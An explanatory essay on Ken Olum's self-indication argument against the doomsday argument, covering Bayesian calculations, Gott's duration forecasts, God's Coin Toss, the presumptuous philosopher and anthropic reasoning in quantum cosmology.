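# Ken Olum's self-indication argument against the doomsday argument

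## What is the doomsday argument, and how does Olum's reply cancel it?

The doomsday argument uses probability to estimate how long humanity will last. It starts from a person's birth rank, their position in the sequence of all humans ever born, which is roughly 60 or 70 billion for people alive around the year 2000. That rank would be ordinary if humanity died out fairly soon, but would fall in a tiny first fraction of the sequence if trillions of people were eventually born. Its proponents conclude that early extinction is considerably more likely than a study of the dangers themselves (war, disease, asteroids) would suggest. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the argument in mostly unpublished lectures, the philosopher John Leslie developed it at length from 1989, and the physicists Holger Nielsen and J. Richard Gott arrived at their own versions.

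Another physicist, Ken D. Olum (2000), replied in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that the argument leaves out the evidence of our own existence. Our birth rank favours a short-lived humanity, but the fact that we exist at all favours a long-lived one by exactly the same factor. The *Philosophical Quarterly* published the paper in 2002.

### The doomsday calculation

Bayes's rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, illustrates it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You do not know which is which. You draw ball number 7 from the left-hand urn. The chance of that draw is one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. To apply the rule, you multiply your earlier odds by that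 ratio, so even odds become 100,000 to 1. The probability that you drew from the ten-ball urn rises from 50% (the prior probability) to 99.999% (the posterior probability).

Carter and Leslie put human history in place of the urn and your birth rank in place of the number on the ball. Nobody drew you from an urn, so this step needs a principle to support it, which Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class. An observer is any being able to reason about its own place in the world. Your reference class is the set of observers you treat yourself as randomly drawn from, which for now can be all the humans who ever live. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, stress that SSA is only a rule for assigning probabilities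 and doesn't require belief in a physical lottery, or a "stochastic time-traveling stork", that scatters people through time.

Olum keeps the arithmetic simple by allowing only two futures. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Either humanity is short-lived (S) and the total will come to 200 billion, or it is long-lived (L) and the total will come to 200 trillion. Under SSA the chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total number of people, so it is one in 200 billion given S and one in 200 trillion given L. Your actual rank is therefore 1,000 times likelier if humanity is short-lived, and the odds of S go up by a factor of 1,000:

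P(S | rank) = P(S) / [P(S) + P(L)/1,000]

Someone who starts by giving S a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, ends with odds of 1,000 to 9, or about 99%. A starting probability of 1% becomes about 91%, and even a starting probability of 0.1% becomes about 50%.

One common objection to so large a jump is that any exact birth rank is improbable whichever future is the true one. That is correct, but the update depends only on how the two probabilities compare. Another objection is that nobody ever *discovers* their birth rank, since we have always known roughly when we live. Bostrom answers with a thought experiment of Leslie's, in which you sit in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your rank. With Olum's figures, learning that your rank was above 200 billion would refute S. Consistency therefore requires that learning it was low enough to fit both futures should raise the probability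 of S. In Bostrom's view, having known your rank all along matters only if you allowed for it when you formed your opinion about humanity's future, and presumably you had not.

### The cancellation

Olum accepts SSA and agrees that an early birth rank favours a short-lived humanity by a factor of 1,000. But he disputes the probability that Carter and Leslie multiply by that factor. He argues that before considering when you were born, you should account for having been born at all. There are a thousand times as many ways for that to happen if humanity's future contains 200 trillion people than if it is short-lived. Bostrom calls the principle behind this the self-indication assumption (SIA): your existence favours each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers who would exist if it were true.

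The proof takes three lines. Let *a* stand for either hypothesis and N(a) for the total number of people on that hypothesis.

1. By SIA, the probability of *a* given that you exist is proportional to N(a) × P(a).
2. By SSA, the probability of your birth rank given *a* is 1/N(a).
3. By Bayes's rule, the probability of *a* given your rank is proportional to the product, 1/N(a) × N(a) × P(a), which is just P(a).

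In the 10% case, the odds of S start at 1 to 9. Taking your existence into account lowers them to 1 to 9,000, so a short-lived humanity is very improbable before you consider your birth rank. Your birth rank then multiplies the odds by 1,000, which brings them back to 1 to 9.

| Probability of a short-lived humanity | Carter and Leslie | Olum |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 10% |
| After allowing for your existence | 10% | 0.011% |
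| After allowing for your birth rank | 99.1% | 10% |

The same cancellation works for any number of hypotheses and any totals, provided each total is at least as large as your birth rank, since your rank rules out smaller totals. It requires your existence to favour each hypothesis in strict proportion to its total population. If your existence favoured populous futures less strongly than that, part of the doomsday shift would remain.

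Dennis Dieks proposed the idea in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1992, about eight years before Olum took it up, though Bostrom and Ćirković find his presentation not very clear. They credit Kopf, Krtouš and Page's *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994) with first showing that the cancellation is exact. They think Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, who published the same result in 1999, found it independently.

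In their version, Kopf and colleagues distinguish two priors. One is the probability that human history contains N people. The other is the probability that you find yourself in a history containing N people, which they assume is larger for larger N. Their analogy is a pair of roads with different numbers of houses, say 10 and 1,000. If you choose a road by tossing a coin, each has a probability of one half. If you instead choose a house at random from all 1,010, it will almost certainly be on the long road. But if you then learn that your house is the seventh from the north end, the probability of each road returns to one half, because each has exactly one seventh house. A doomsday calculation correctly turns the uneven probabilities back into even ones, but someone who began with the probabilities of the roads themselves doesn't need it. Kopf and colleagues therefore call the doomsday argument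 unnecessary rather than wrong. They also report that Leslie had already considered and rejected the objection.

Dieks came to think that the cancellation does not need SIA. In *Reasoning About the Future* (2005), he argues that our ordinary estimates of the chance of extinction already take account of the date, because we apply them to events a certain time from now. A person who forgot the date would have to revise those estimates drastically, and would revise them back on learning it again.

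Olum's own contribution was to argue that we should accept SIA. Earlier writers had mostly just pointed out that it cancels the doomsday shift. Olum also addressed the objections to SIA, including Bostrom's example of a presumptuous philosopher who uses it to settle a question of physics without an experiment.

### Gott's version

Gott reasons from elapsed time instead of births and makes a forecast in years. If you observe something at a moment that isn't special, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of its lifetime. At the start of that interval, 2.5% of the lifetime has passed and 97.5% remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. Gott concludes with 95% confidence that the future will fall between those limits. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so it would have between 5,100 and 7.8 million years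 left.

He applied the same reasoning to the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969 when it was eight years old. Using the middle half of its life instead of the middle 95%, he gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

Gott's argument is less similar to the Carter–Leslie argument than it looks. Monton and Kierland (2006) point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that the Carter–Leslie argument starts from whatever prior you hold and always shifts it towards an earlier end for humanity. Gott's argument fixes the prior, so it would make a person who saw almost no hope of humanity lasting a million years more optimistic.

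Olum's first criticism targets that fixed prior. Gott's original article did not mention a prior. After P. Buch pointed this out in a letter to *Nature*, Gott adopted one in which the probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T, so that every tenfold range of durations, such as one to ten years or ten to a hundred, is equally likely. Since there are infinitely many such ranges, the chance of landing in any one of them is zero. Gott proposed a cutoff at 10 to the power 5,000,000 years, but the result is still implausible. Olum applies the prior to the Berlin Wall on the day it went up. With the cutoff, the probability that the wall would last between one year and 100,000 years is one in a million, which nobody believes.

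The other fault, which Buch had also noticed, is closer to the dispute over doomsday. Things that last a long time are likelier to be under way when you happen to look. Suppose that equal numbers of one-year and ten-year projects begin every month. At any given moment, about ten times as many ten-year projects will be in progress, so if you come across a project in progress, you should multiply the odds that it is a long one by ten. Learning its age weights each possible total lifetime T by 1/T, which favours short lifetimes, but the chance of having found it under way weights each by T, so the two factors cancel. You learn from the age only that the total lifetime is at least that long, and for anything further you rely on your prior.

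The right answer is known for radioactive decay. An unstable nucleus has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long it has already survived. Olum shows that Gott's reasoning, even with the correct prior for a nucleus, wrongly puts an extra factor of 1/T into the result, and that including the neglected factor corrects this. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000), from which Olum draws part of his criticism, has a similar example that shows how large the errors are. An atom with a mean excited lifetime of 20 minutes was excited 15 minutes ago. Its true chance of staying excited for at least another hour is 5%, but Gott's rule gives 20%. Olum's formula for the half-corrected version, with the right prior but without the neglected factor, gives about 1.5%, which is too pessimistic in the same way that Olum thinks the doomsday argument is.

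### Why Gott's forecasts often came true

On 27 May 1993, the day his article appeared, Gott forecast with 95% confidence when each of the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows then listed in *The New Yorker* would close. By the time *How to Predict Everything* described the test, 36 had closed, all within his intervals. According to an article quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), 42 had closed by 2016 and two were still running. If Gott's reasoning is faulty, the success of his forecasts needs another explanation.

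Olum used a theatre database to calculate the running times of the Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990, leaving out the roughly 5% without usable dates. He sorted the shows into ranges that double in length (one day, two to three days, and so on). The number of shows per range peaks at around 50 to 100 days and falls steeply afterwards, whereas if Gott's prior were right, every range would hold the same number.

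Gott's rule comes close to the right answer because the probability of a lifetime T falls beyond the peak, roughly in proportion to 1/T^1.7 if we set aside a few extremely long runs. Gott starts from 1/T, which makes long runs too likely, then multiplies by another 1/T without the compensating factor of T, which gives 1/T². These two mistakes partly cancel. Taken at face value, Olum's curve gives a show past the peak about a 62% chance of running to twice its present age, while Gott's rule gives 50%.

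The errors offset each other less well for new shows. Olum's example is a show that has been open for 4 days. (The preprint has "44 days", but its multiplication, 4 × 39 = 156, requires 4.) Gott's rule gives such a show a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but the chance is 78% in Olum's data. Very few of the 44 shows were that new when Gott made his forecasts, so this weakness had little effect on his results.

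The width of the intervals also helped. *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days, and Caves notes that Gott's forecast ranged from 100 more days to 415 more years. A sharper test is to check the long survivals that the rule rates as highly probable. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott thought the bet was biased against his theory and told Physics World, "I don't do bets." Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

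The dogs are not quite a fair test of what Gott meant. Monton and Kierland note that he intended his rule only for cases where we know nothing about typical lifetimes, and that he conceded it does not apply to a nucleus with a known decay rate. They also defend the weaker claim that when we are that ignorant, a greater age is evidence of a longer future. Caves can accept much of this. His 2008 analysis derives Gott's rule from a prior proportional to 1/T², which suits phenomena with no recognisable time scale but not dogs, plays or governments, which all have one.

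Olum sees the factor that Gott leaves out as a close relative of SIA, since in both cases the chance of being there to make the observation cancels what one seemed to learn from it. This factor is easier to justify for nuclei and Broadway shows than for humanity, because long-lived and short-lived ones all exist and one can count how many are under way. Humanity has only one history, and the trillions of people in the longer version of it may never live. Olum calls the answer to Gott clear and the answer to Carter and Leslie less clear.

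## Why does Olum count possible people like actual ones?

Under SIA, the people who would exist if a hypothesis were true carry the same weight as people who do exist. Olum argues for this with a thought experiment borrowed from Leslie and Bostrom.

### God's Coin Toss

God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into the other rooms, and everybody knows the rules. Heads stands for a short-lived humanity, tails for a long-lived one, and your room number for your birth rank. You see that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

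Leslie and Bostrom reason that before you look, the probability of heads is 1/2, because the coin is fair. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of being there if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore shifts the odds from even to 100 to 1 in favor of heads, which raises the probability of heads to 0.99.

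Under SIA, the probability of heads is only about 0.01 before you look at your room number, because tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads. Seeing a low number then favours heads by a factor of 100, which brings the probability back to 1/2. Olum also shows this by counting the ways you could be in a low-numbered room, which are ten if the coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails.

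| Probability of heads | SSA alone | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see your room number | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| After you see that it is 10 or lower | 0.99 | 0.5 |

If God creates both sets of rooms instead of tossing a coin, all sides agree that you are probably in the large set before you see your room number, and equally likely to be in either set once you see that it is low. They disagree only about whether a thousand possible people should count as much as a thousand actual ones.

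The positive case for SSA does not settle whether possible people should count like actual ones. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, imagines a dungeon of a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in red ones. Each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, and if they all bet that way, 90% of them win. Olum can agree, since all hundred prisoners exist. In Bostrom's next case, which is closer to the dispute, a machine creates one person in cell 1 and then, depending on a coin toss, either stops or fills ninety-nine more cells. Bostrom thinks it plausible that, before learning your cell number, you should assign a probability of 1/2 to the machine stopping after one person. If so, you should raise that probability to 100/101 when you learn that you are in cell 1. Olum rejects the initial probability of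 1/2.

To find the right starting point, Olum replaces God with an experimenter who has a very large pool of volunteers in separate waiting rooms. In his random version, she tosses a fair coin and draws ten volunteers from the pool on heads or a thousand on tails. If she picks you, you should be 99% confident of tails, because she was a hundred times more likely to pick you on tails than on heads. Learning that your room number is low then returns your confidence in tails to 1/2.

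In the guaranteed version, she has promised you a place. If the coin lands heads, she takes you and nine others. If it lands tails, she takes you and 999 others. She assigns the rooms at random. Since you knew you would take part, you learn nothing when the experiment begins, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. If you then see a low room number, it rises to 0.99.

Olum expects everyone to accept both answers, but which version coming into existence resembles is still disputed. The doomsday argument fails if it is like being picked from the pool and works if it is like having a promised place.

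### Symmetry and continuity

The experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people, because heads leaves room for only ten. If the coin lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand subjects had no guarantee, so they started with different information from those who did. In God's Coin Toss everyone has the same information, which is why Olum thinks it resembles the random version. He adds that knowing you exist doesn't change this, because a volunteer in a numbered room also knows that the experimenter picked her, and in the random version this is what makes tails likely. For God's Coin Toss to match the guaranteed version, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you however the coin fell, and that on tails he also created hundreds of people whom he was not bound to create.

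Defenders of SSA need not believe that. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) offers a minimal reading of the sampling idea, in which you imagine that you don't yet know what your memories contain, only that they are among those the universe has produced. Everybody can say this, so nobody has a special status. But this reading also limits the draw to people who actually exist, which is the point in dispute. The symmetry argument therefore defeats the comparison with a promised place more clearly than it defeats SSA.

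Olum's other direct argument varies the number of people. Suppose that tails always creates ten billion people and heads creates N, a number you know. Under SIA, the probability of heads before you see a room number is N/(N + 10 billion). It is 1/2 if N is ten billion, about 1% if N is 100 million, one in ten billion if N is 1, and zero if N is 0. Under SSA, it stays at 1/2 as long as heads creates at least one person, then drops to zero if heads creates nobody. Olum finds this sudden drop strange.

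It looks less strange given that people come in whole numbers. Suppose heads has a 1% chance of creating one person and otherwise creates nobody. A follower of SSA who finds that they exist must lower the probability of heads to about 1%, and that probability approaches zero as the chance of creating the person does. Your existence is evidence under SSA too, but only against hypotheses on which there might have been no observers. The two sides disagree about whether it should also favour a billion observers over one, and the continuity argument gives SSA's defenders little new reason to change their minds.

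### Betting on the toss

Suppose God tosses the coin a thousand times and creates a new batch of people each time. There will be about 500 small batches and 500 large ones. Each batch has ten people in its low-numbered rooms, so about 5,000 people are in such rooms after heads and another 5,000 after tails. If you are one of them, the right probability of heads is 1/2, and SSA gives the same answer because all these people exist. SSA gives 0.99 only if God tosses the coin just once.

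Olum objects that the odds you use should not be so far from the odds at which it would pay to bet. Someone who trusted the 0.99 probability of heads and staked $99 to win $1 on heads every time they woke in a low-numbered room would lose an average of $49 per bet. Leslie accepted this consequence, writing in a passage Olum quotes that in such cases "we must reject the intuition" that probabilities should match the bets that would win most over endless repetitions.

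*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) gives some support to Leslie's caution. It finds that neither betting nor long-run frequencies give a clear answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss and erases the memory of the first waking. Scoring the bets by toss gives a different result from scoring them by waking. The same ambiguity affects God's Coin Toss before people see their room numbers, since a guess of heads is right on half of the tosses but for only 1% of the people. The ambiguity disappears once they see the numbers. Ten people occupy rooms 1 to 10 however the coin lands, so for them both ways of scoring give heads a probability of 1/2. Betting therefore counts against SSA's 0.99 for heads, though it doesn't establish the 0.01 from which SIA starts. Bostrom also can't dismiss such bets as easily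 as Leslie can, because he supports the dungeon case partly by considering what happens to prisoners who bet, and what happens over many repetitions.

### The exploding star

In one thought experiment, astronomers discover that a nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. Humanity adopts a binding plan to colonise space if and only if the star explodes. Colonisation would multiply the total number of people who ever live by 1,000. Under SSA, your early birth rank is 1,000 times less likely if the star explodes than if it doesn't. This lowers the odds of an explosion from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of just under 1%.

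So a population policy seems to have made a star safe. Olum points out that the calculation also works if the star has already exploded, or failed to, and the effects have yet to reach us, in which case the policy seems to change the past. Under SIA, the probability of an explosion stays at 90%, because your existence raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 9,000 to 1 and your birth rank divides them by 1,000. In a milder example of Olum's, a gambler with fair dice intends to spend any winnings on space colonies. Without SIA, the same reasoning implies that she should expect to win less often than the dice suggest.

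Olum's supernova example is a version of a problem Bostrom had already raised. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines an all-powerful world government that makes the same kind of plan against a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of occurring. He accepts the arithmetic but denies that the plan gives anyone control over the bursts. The government's decision would indicate that the bursts were not coming without preventing them, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it.

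Bostrom works this out most fully for Adam and Eve. They are the only people alive, and they resolve to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The ordinary chance of such a deer passing is one in 10,000. But being among the first two people is a billion times more likely if there are only ever two people than if there are two billion, so under SSA Adam should expect the deer at odds of about 100,000 to 1. An onlooker outside Adam's reference class would still put the chance at one in 10,000.

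According to Bostrom, if Adam had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come. To judge what would have happened, we consider the possible world most like ours in which Adam forms the plan, with our laws of nature and the deer roughly where they were. Adam would have reasoned well and been wrong, like the ten prisoners in red cells. A rule of probability is bound to mislead some people in unusual positions.

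This commits Bostrom to two claims that Olum finds hard to accept. The first is that we have strong reason to think that if we adopt the plan, we will have brought about the result. The second is that if we don't adopt it, it is false that adopting it would have brought about the result. Bostrom explains this by saying that your confidence in the plan depends on knowing your birth rank, whereas facts about what would have happened do not involve anyone's birth rank. Olum finds it easier to conclude that the reasoning behind such powers, and behind the doomsday argument, is incorrect.

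A long run of successes would need an enormous number of people (around 10^40 descendants for ten deer in a row), and Bostrom argues that under SSA we should think it astronomically unlikely that we will ever be able to carry out such a scheme. Olum's example, with a single star, needs only a thousandfold expansion. Even if the distinction between signs and causes is sound, people who had measured a 90% risk would still have to regard it as 1% once they had committed themselves to the plan. Bostrom notes that some decision theories, those that do not require an act to cause the good outcome, would then recommend adopting the plan. He calls the comparable advice to Adam "deeply counterintuitive" and gives consequences of this kind as his reason for moving beyond the unrestricted form of SSA.

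Olum also tried to devise a laboratory version of the supernova. The experimenter assigns people at random to rooms 1 to 10, and the person in room 10 then calls a coin toss. If the call is wrong, she fills the other 990 rooms. You learn nothing about the call from finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms. You would learn something only if she knew beforehand whether the call would succeed, and placed you in one of the first ten rooms if it would and in any of the thousand if it wouldn't. Being in one of the first ten would then make a correct call 99% likely, but only because she had passed her foreknowledge on to you. If the outcome of the toss is truly undetermined, nobody can run this experiment. Olum suspects that this is why Leslie restricts the doomsday argument to a world without "radical indeterminism". Bostrom thinks determinism is irrelevant, and adds that we can in any case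 judge SSA by what it would imply if we knew the world was deterministic.

### Quantum mechanics and distant civilisations

Whether any coin is truly undetermined depends partly on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. On single-history interpretations, such as Copenhagen, only one possible outcome of a quantum event occurs. On the many-worlds interpretation, all of them occur, in separate branches. If God's coin is a quantum event and many-worlds is correct, both sets of people exist, and even advocates of the doomsday argument agree that it doesn't apply. Olum finds it odd that the likelihood of a disaster should depend on the interpretation, since the physical processes that might destroy us are the same either way. He makes a similar complaint about extraterrestrials. Bostrom holds that the doomsday shift disappears if there are many civilisations that last for varying lengths of time,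 so our prospects would seem to depend on places that can never send us a signal.

A defender of SSA can answer that these probabilities are degrees of belief, not physical chances. Bostrom illustrates the distinction with Quantum Joe, who is alone in the cosmos and builds a device that has a 10% chance of producing a zero and creates ten thousand clones if it produces any other digit. Under SSA, Joe should be more than 99.9% confident of a zero. Bostrom thinks Joe can consistently believe this and accept that the physical chance is 10%, because his place in the sequence of observers is information that the physical chance doesn't reflect. Likewise, distant civilisations could affect what we ought to believe about our future without affecting the future itself. This answer requires no mysterious influence, but someone who shares Olum's intuition will still find the beliefs strange.

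In quantum cosmology, a theory supplies a wave function for the whole universe. The wave function evolves into a great many branches with different conditions, most of them without life, and each branch has a measure (the square of the size of its coefficient) that plays the role of a probability. To test such a theory, we need to know what it implies an observer will probably see. Olum includes the observers in every branch, weights each by the measure of the branch, and treats you as a random draw from them all. Under SSA, the answer depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, because you are drawn from a single branch if only one is real, but from all of them if they are all real. Olum takes this ambiguity as a reason not to use SSA to evaluate theories.

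Bostrom and Ćirković consider it a merit because it might let us tell the interpretations apart by observation. In their model, World A has 10^10 observers and a measure of 1 − 10^−30, while World B has 10^50 observers and a measure of 10^−30.

- If there is a single history, the probability of finding yourself in World B is just its measure, 10^−30.
- If both worlds exist, World A has a weight of about 10^10 × 1 = 10^10 and World B has 10^50 × 10^−30 = 10^20. The probability of finding yourself in World B is 10^20/(10^20 + 10^10), or all but about one part in ten billion.

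Someone who starts with even odds and finds that they live in World B should therefore favour many-worlds by 10^30 to 1. If they instead find that they live in World A, they should favour a single history by about 10^10 to 1.

Under SIA, the observation doesn't favour either many-worlds or a single history. The single-history chance of World B is tiny, but SIA multiplies it by the number of observers there, which again gives 10^20 against 10^10. This agreement between the two theories depends on Olum's weighting of observers by measure. Without this weighting, many-worlds would contain far more observers on average than a single history, so SIA would favour it before any observation.

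Bostrom and Ćirković credit the idea to the physicist Don Page, one of Kopf's co-authors. In *Can Quantum Cosmology Give Observational Consequences of Many-Worlds Quantum Theory?*, Page compares the single-history and many-worlds interpretations to two ways of handing out lottery tickets. In a single history each world gets tickets in proportion to its measure, and in many-worlds each observer does. His own World A is a collapsing universe and his World B an expanding one, so astronomers have already made the observation that decides between them. He also applied the test to a simplified version of the Hartle–Hawking proposal for the initial state of the universe. With a single history, the probability that observers would mostly see expansion, given that there were any observers, was about one in 10 to the power of a billion. Page calls the calculation highly speculative.

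Page (2011), in *Statistical Evidence Against Simple Forms of Wavefunction Collapse*, makes the same argument from the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. Its value is far smaller than it might have been, which lets galaxies form. With a single history, he puts the probability of so small a value at about 3 × 10^−122 for an infinite universe and, more conservatively, at less than one in a million for a finite one. These figures assume that the initial state spreads its measure over a wide range of values, that collapse picks one value for the whole universe, and that observers don't influence which one. As Bostrom and Ćirković acknowledge, such a test applies to an interpretation together with a theory of the measures, so a surprising result might count against the theory instead. Still, Page's examples make it hard to treat the dependence on interpretation as simply a defect,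 because different observers exist under single-history and many-worlds theories. The examples are less effective as an answer to Olum's complaint about ordinary disasters.

### Who belongs in the reference class

In another of Olum's cases, heads creates ten humans and tails creates ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You can see that you are human. Under SSA, the probability of heads is 0.99 if chimpanzees belong to your reference class, because on tails you would probably have been one. If they don't belong to it, perhaps because they cannot follow philosophical arguments, the probability is 1/2. Under SSA you therefore need a view about chimpanzees' intellect, even though you know you are not one. Under SIA, the probability is 1/2 either way. Including the chimpanzees makes tails a hundred times more likely at first, but finding that you are human cancels that factor.

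Bostrom and Ćirković call the policy of counting every observer "far from innocent". They agree with Olum that SSA has counterintuitive consequences when the reference class includes everyone. To avoid these consequences, Bostrom proposes replacing unrestricted SSA with a theory that lets the class vary with a person's situation.

Several of Olum's objections depend on a wide reference class. The risk from the supernova falls only if the future colonists are in your reference class; otherwise it stays at 90%. Distant civilisations matter only if their members are in the class too. Even the 0.99 in God's Coin Toss, and so the bettor's losses, depends on still counting the people in rooms 11 to 1,000 after you have seen that you are not one of them. But the doomsday argument also needs a class this wide, because it compares us with people who may be born long after us.

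Narrowing the reference class does not remove the jump from 1/2 to 0, which occurs with any class you belong to. It also doesn't answer the objection to Bostrom and Ćirković about quantum cosmology, since they say that their own theory agrees with SSA applied to all observers in that case.

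## Does the self-indication assumption prove too much?

SIA cancels the doomsday shift by making populous hypotheses more probable, but it also favors populous hypotheses that have nothing to do with humanity's future. Its critics think some of the results are worse than the doomsday argument. Leslie's example was a theory about where planets form.

### Planets in a special zone

In 1983 L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets, and therefore observers, occur only around stars near the corotation distance, where stars circle the galaxy at the same rate as its spiral arms. Suppose he had proposed this before anyone knew the Sun's position, and astronomers then found the Sun in that zone. Leslie thinks this discovery would plainly favour Marochnik's theory over a rival theory that planets are everywhere. Under SIA, the discovery seems not to favour Marochnik's theory over its rival.

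Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, suggests that the zone might cover between 1% and 10% of the galaxy. If it covers 1%, the rival theory implies a hundred times as many observers. If the two theories are otherwise equally credible, Marochnik's theory therefore starts with a probability of about 1% under SIA. Finding the Sun in the zone is a hundred times as likely on Marochnik's theory, which brings its probability back to 50%. Under SSA alone, its probability would have risen from 50% to 99%.

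Olum replies that a rise from 1% to 50% is strong support, and that the theory reaches only 50% because it started so low. He compares the two theories to two equally common kinds of galaxy, one with planets around every star and one with planets only in the zone. If you learn that you live in the zone, you should consider both kinds of galaxy equally likely, since both have equally many planets there. He admits that it is "quite counterintuitive" to be undecided about a theory after it makes a correct prediction.

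Ćirković objects in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001) that this begs the question, because the only reason to give Marochnik's theory a prior probability of 1% is SIA itself. That seems right. The comparison with galaxies doesn't help, because both kinds of galaxy exist, while the dispute is about observers who may not exist.

Neal argues for even odds, the answer SIA gives, without assuming SIA. He imagines that a dozen intelligent plasma beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. The ones in our Sun discover us before anyone knows where the Sun lies. Because planets are rare on Marochnik's theory, these beings count our existence as evidence against it, by a factor of 100. They then learn that the Sun is in the zone, which favors the theory by the same factor and returns them to even odds. They now have the same evidence as we do, so we should presumably agree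 with them.

A follower of SSA can still reach agreement with the star-beings by putting both species in one reference class. The star-beings then favour Marochnik's theory from the start, because they would be less unusual in a universe with few planet-dwellers. But this is doomsday reasoning in another setting, and it makes our confidence in Marochnik's theory depend on the number of star-beings. With a dozen per star, both species end at 99% for his theory, and with trillions per star they end at 50%. Neal's case shows that Leslie's objection to SIA has much less force for someone who already finds doomsday reasoning absurd, though it doesn't refute SSA.

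### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's own example has much larger numbers. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which their other evidence favours equally. The universe is finite under both, with a trillion trillion observers under one and a trillion trillion trillion under the other. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, since under SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable.

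Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories are equally credible beforehand, but suggests that they may not be. A crank might believe that every planet has 10 to the power 10^100 copies of itself "on other planes". Under SIA, the number of copies raises the probability of this belief so much that even a tiny chance that every scientist is wrong would make it probable. To avoid this, we must give the belief a prior probability below one in 10 to the power 10^100, and it seems hard to justify being that confident that the crank is wrong.

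Olum thinks we show this kind of confidence in ordinary life. Suppose a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises you $10 tomorrow. If you refuse, and you care only about your expected winnings, you must think the chance of repayment is below 10%. You wouldn't put it below one in a million, because people who make such promises are sometimes honest. Yet you would also refuse if he promised $10 million, so you must think the chance of his paying that much is below one in ten million. As the promised amount grows, the chance you assign to repayment must fall at least in proportion.

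Perhaps a theory should lose probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. With this size-penalising prior, a universe a trillion times larger starts with a trillionth of the probability. SIA then raises its probability by the same factor, so the physicists still need their experiment to decide between the theories. SIA still cancels the doomsday argument, because a short-lived and a long-lived humanity can live in universes of the same size.

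The stranger is a poor analogy for cosmology, because a swindler has a motive to exaggerate and nothing comparable makes large universes suspect. Ćirković says that he would happily hand over the dollar unless something else about the man made him suspicious. He prefers a slot machine of unknown design, where a prize of a million dollars is a better reason to play than a prize of ten. Olum conceded to him that the original example carries a lot of social context.

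### Bostrom and Ćirković's reply

Bostrom and Ćirković looked for another justification for what they call the "OLUM-prior". It can't come from the doomsday argument, they say, because the philosopher doesn't know his birth rank among all the observers in the cosmos. It might come from Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, but scientists use the razor against surplus assumptions, not surplus matter. Nobody rejects a theory merely because it implies a great many electrons. Cosmologists are not reluctant to believe in an enormous universe, and most of them probably think that it is infinite. The example also stipulates that the two theories are equally credible. Unless that stipulation is incoherent, we can use the example to test SIA whatever priors we should hold in real life.

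This last point is the hardest for Olum to answer, because he uses his prior to change the example instead of defending SIA's conclusion about it. Neal questions the stipulation for a different reason. Suppose space is a vast torus on one theory and a much smaller sphere on the other. It seems arbitrary to him to consider the torus less likely because of its size, but also arbitrary to call the two equally likely, since neither evolution nor experience has given us any basis for an opinion. He therefore concludes that cases where theories differ in the size of the universe don't clearly count for or against SIA.

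Bostrom and Ćirković then describe a case to which the size penalty does not apply. In 2200, physicists are choosing between two new theories that agree about the size of the cosmos. Observers are a trillion times more densely spread on one theory than on the other, though civilisations are still too far apart for us to see any others. The philosopher is again certain of the populous theory. The physicists offer to pay him $1,000 if their experiment supports it, provided he pays them $10,000 if it doesn't. He accepts and loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, so they propose to repeat it. He began with odds of a trillion to one, so he still favours his theory by a million to one, and he takes the same bet again.

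Penalising size doesn't answer the second philosopher, but Olum could extend the penalty to the number of observers. This "OLUM\*-prior" would meet the objection, but it would also cancel SIA everywhere. In his two-futures example, the odds of early extinction start at 1 to 9. The new penalty multiplies those odds by 1,000 because the long-lived future has 1,000 times as many people. SIA divides them by 1,000, and the early birth rank multiplies them by 1,000 again. This restores the doomsday argument, with the probability of early extinction back at 99%.

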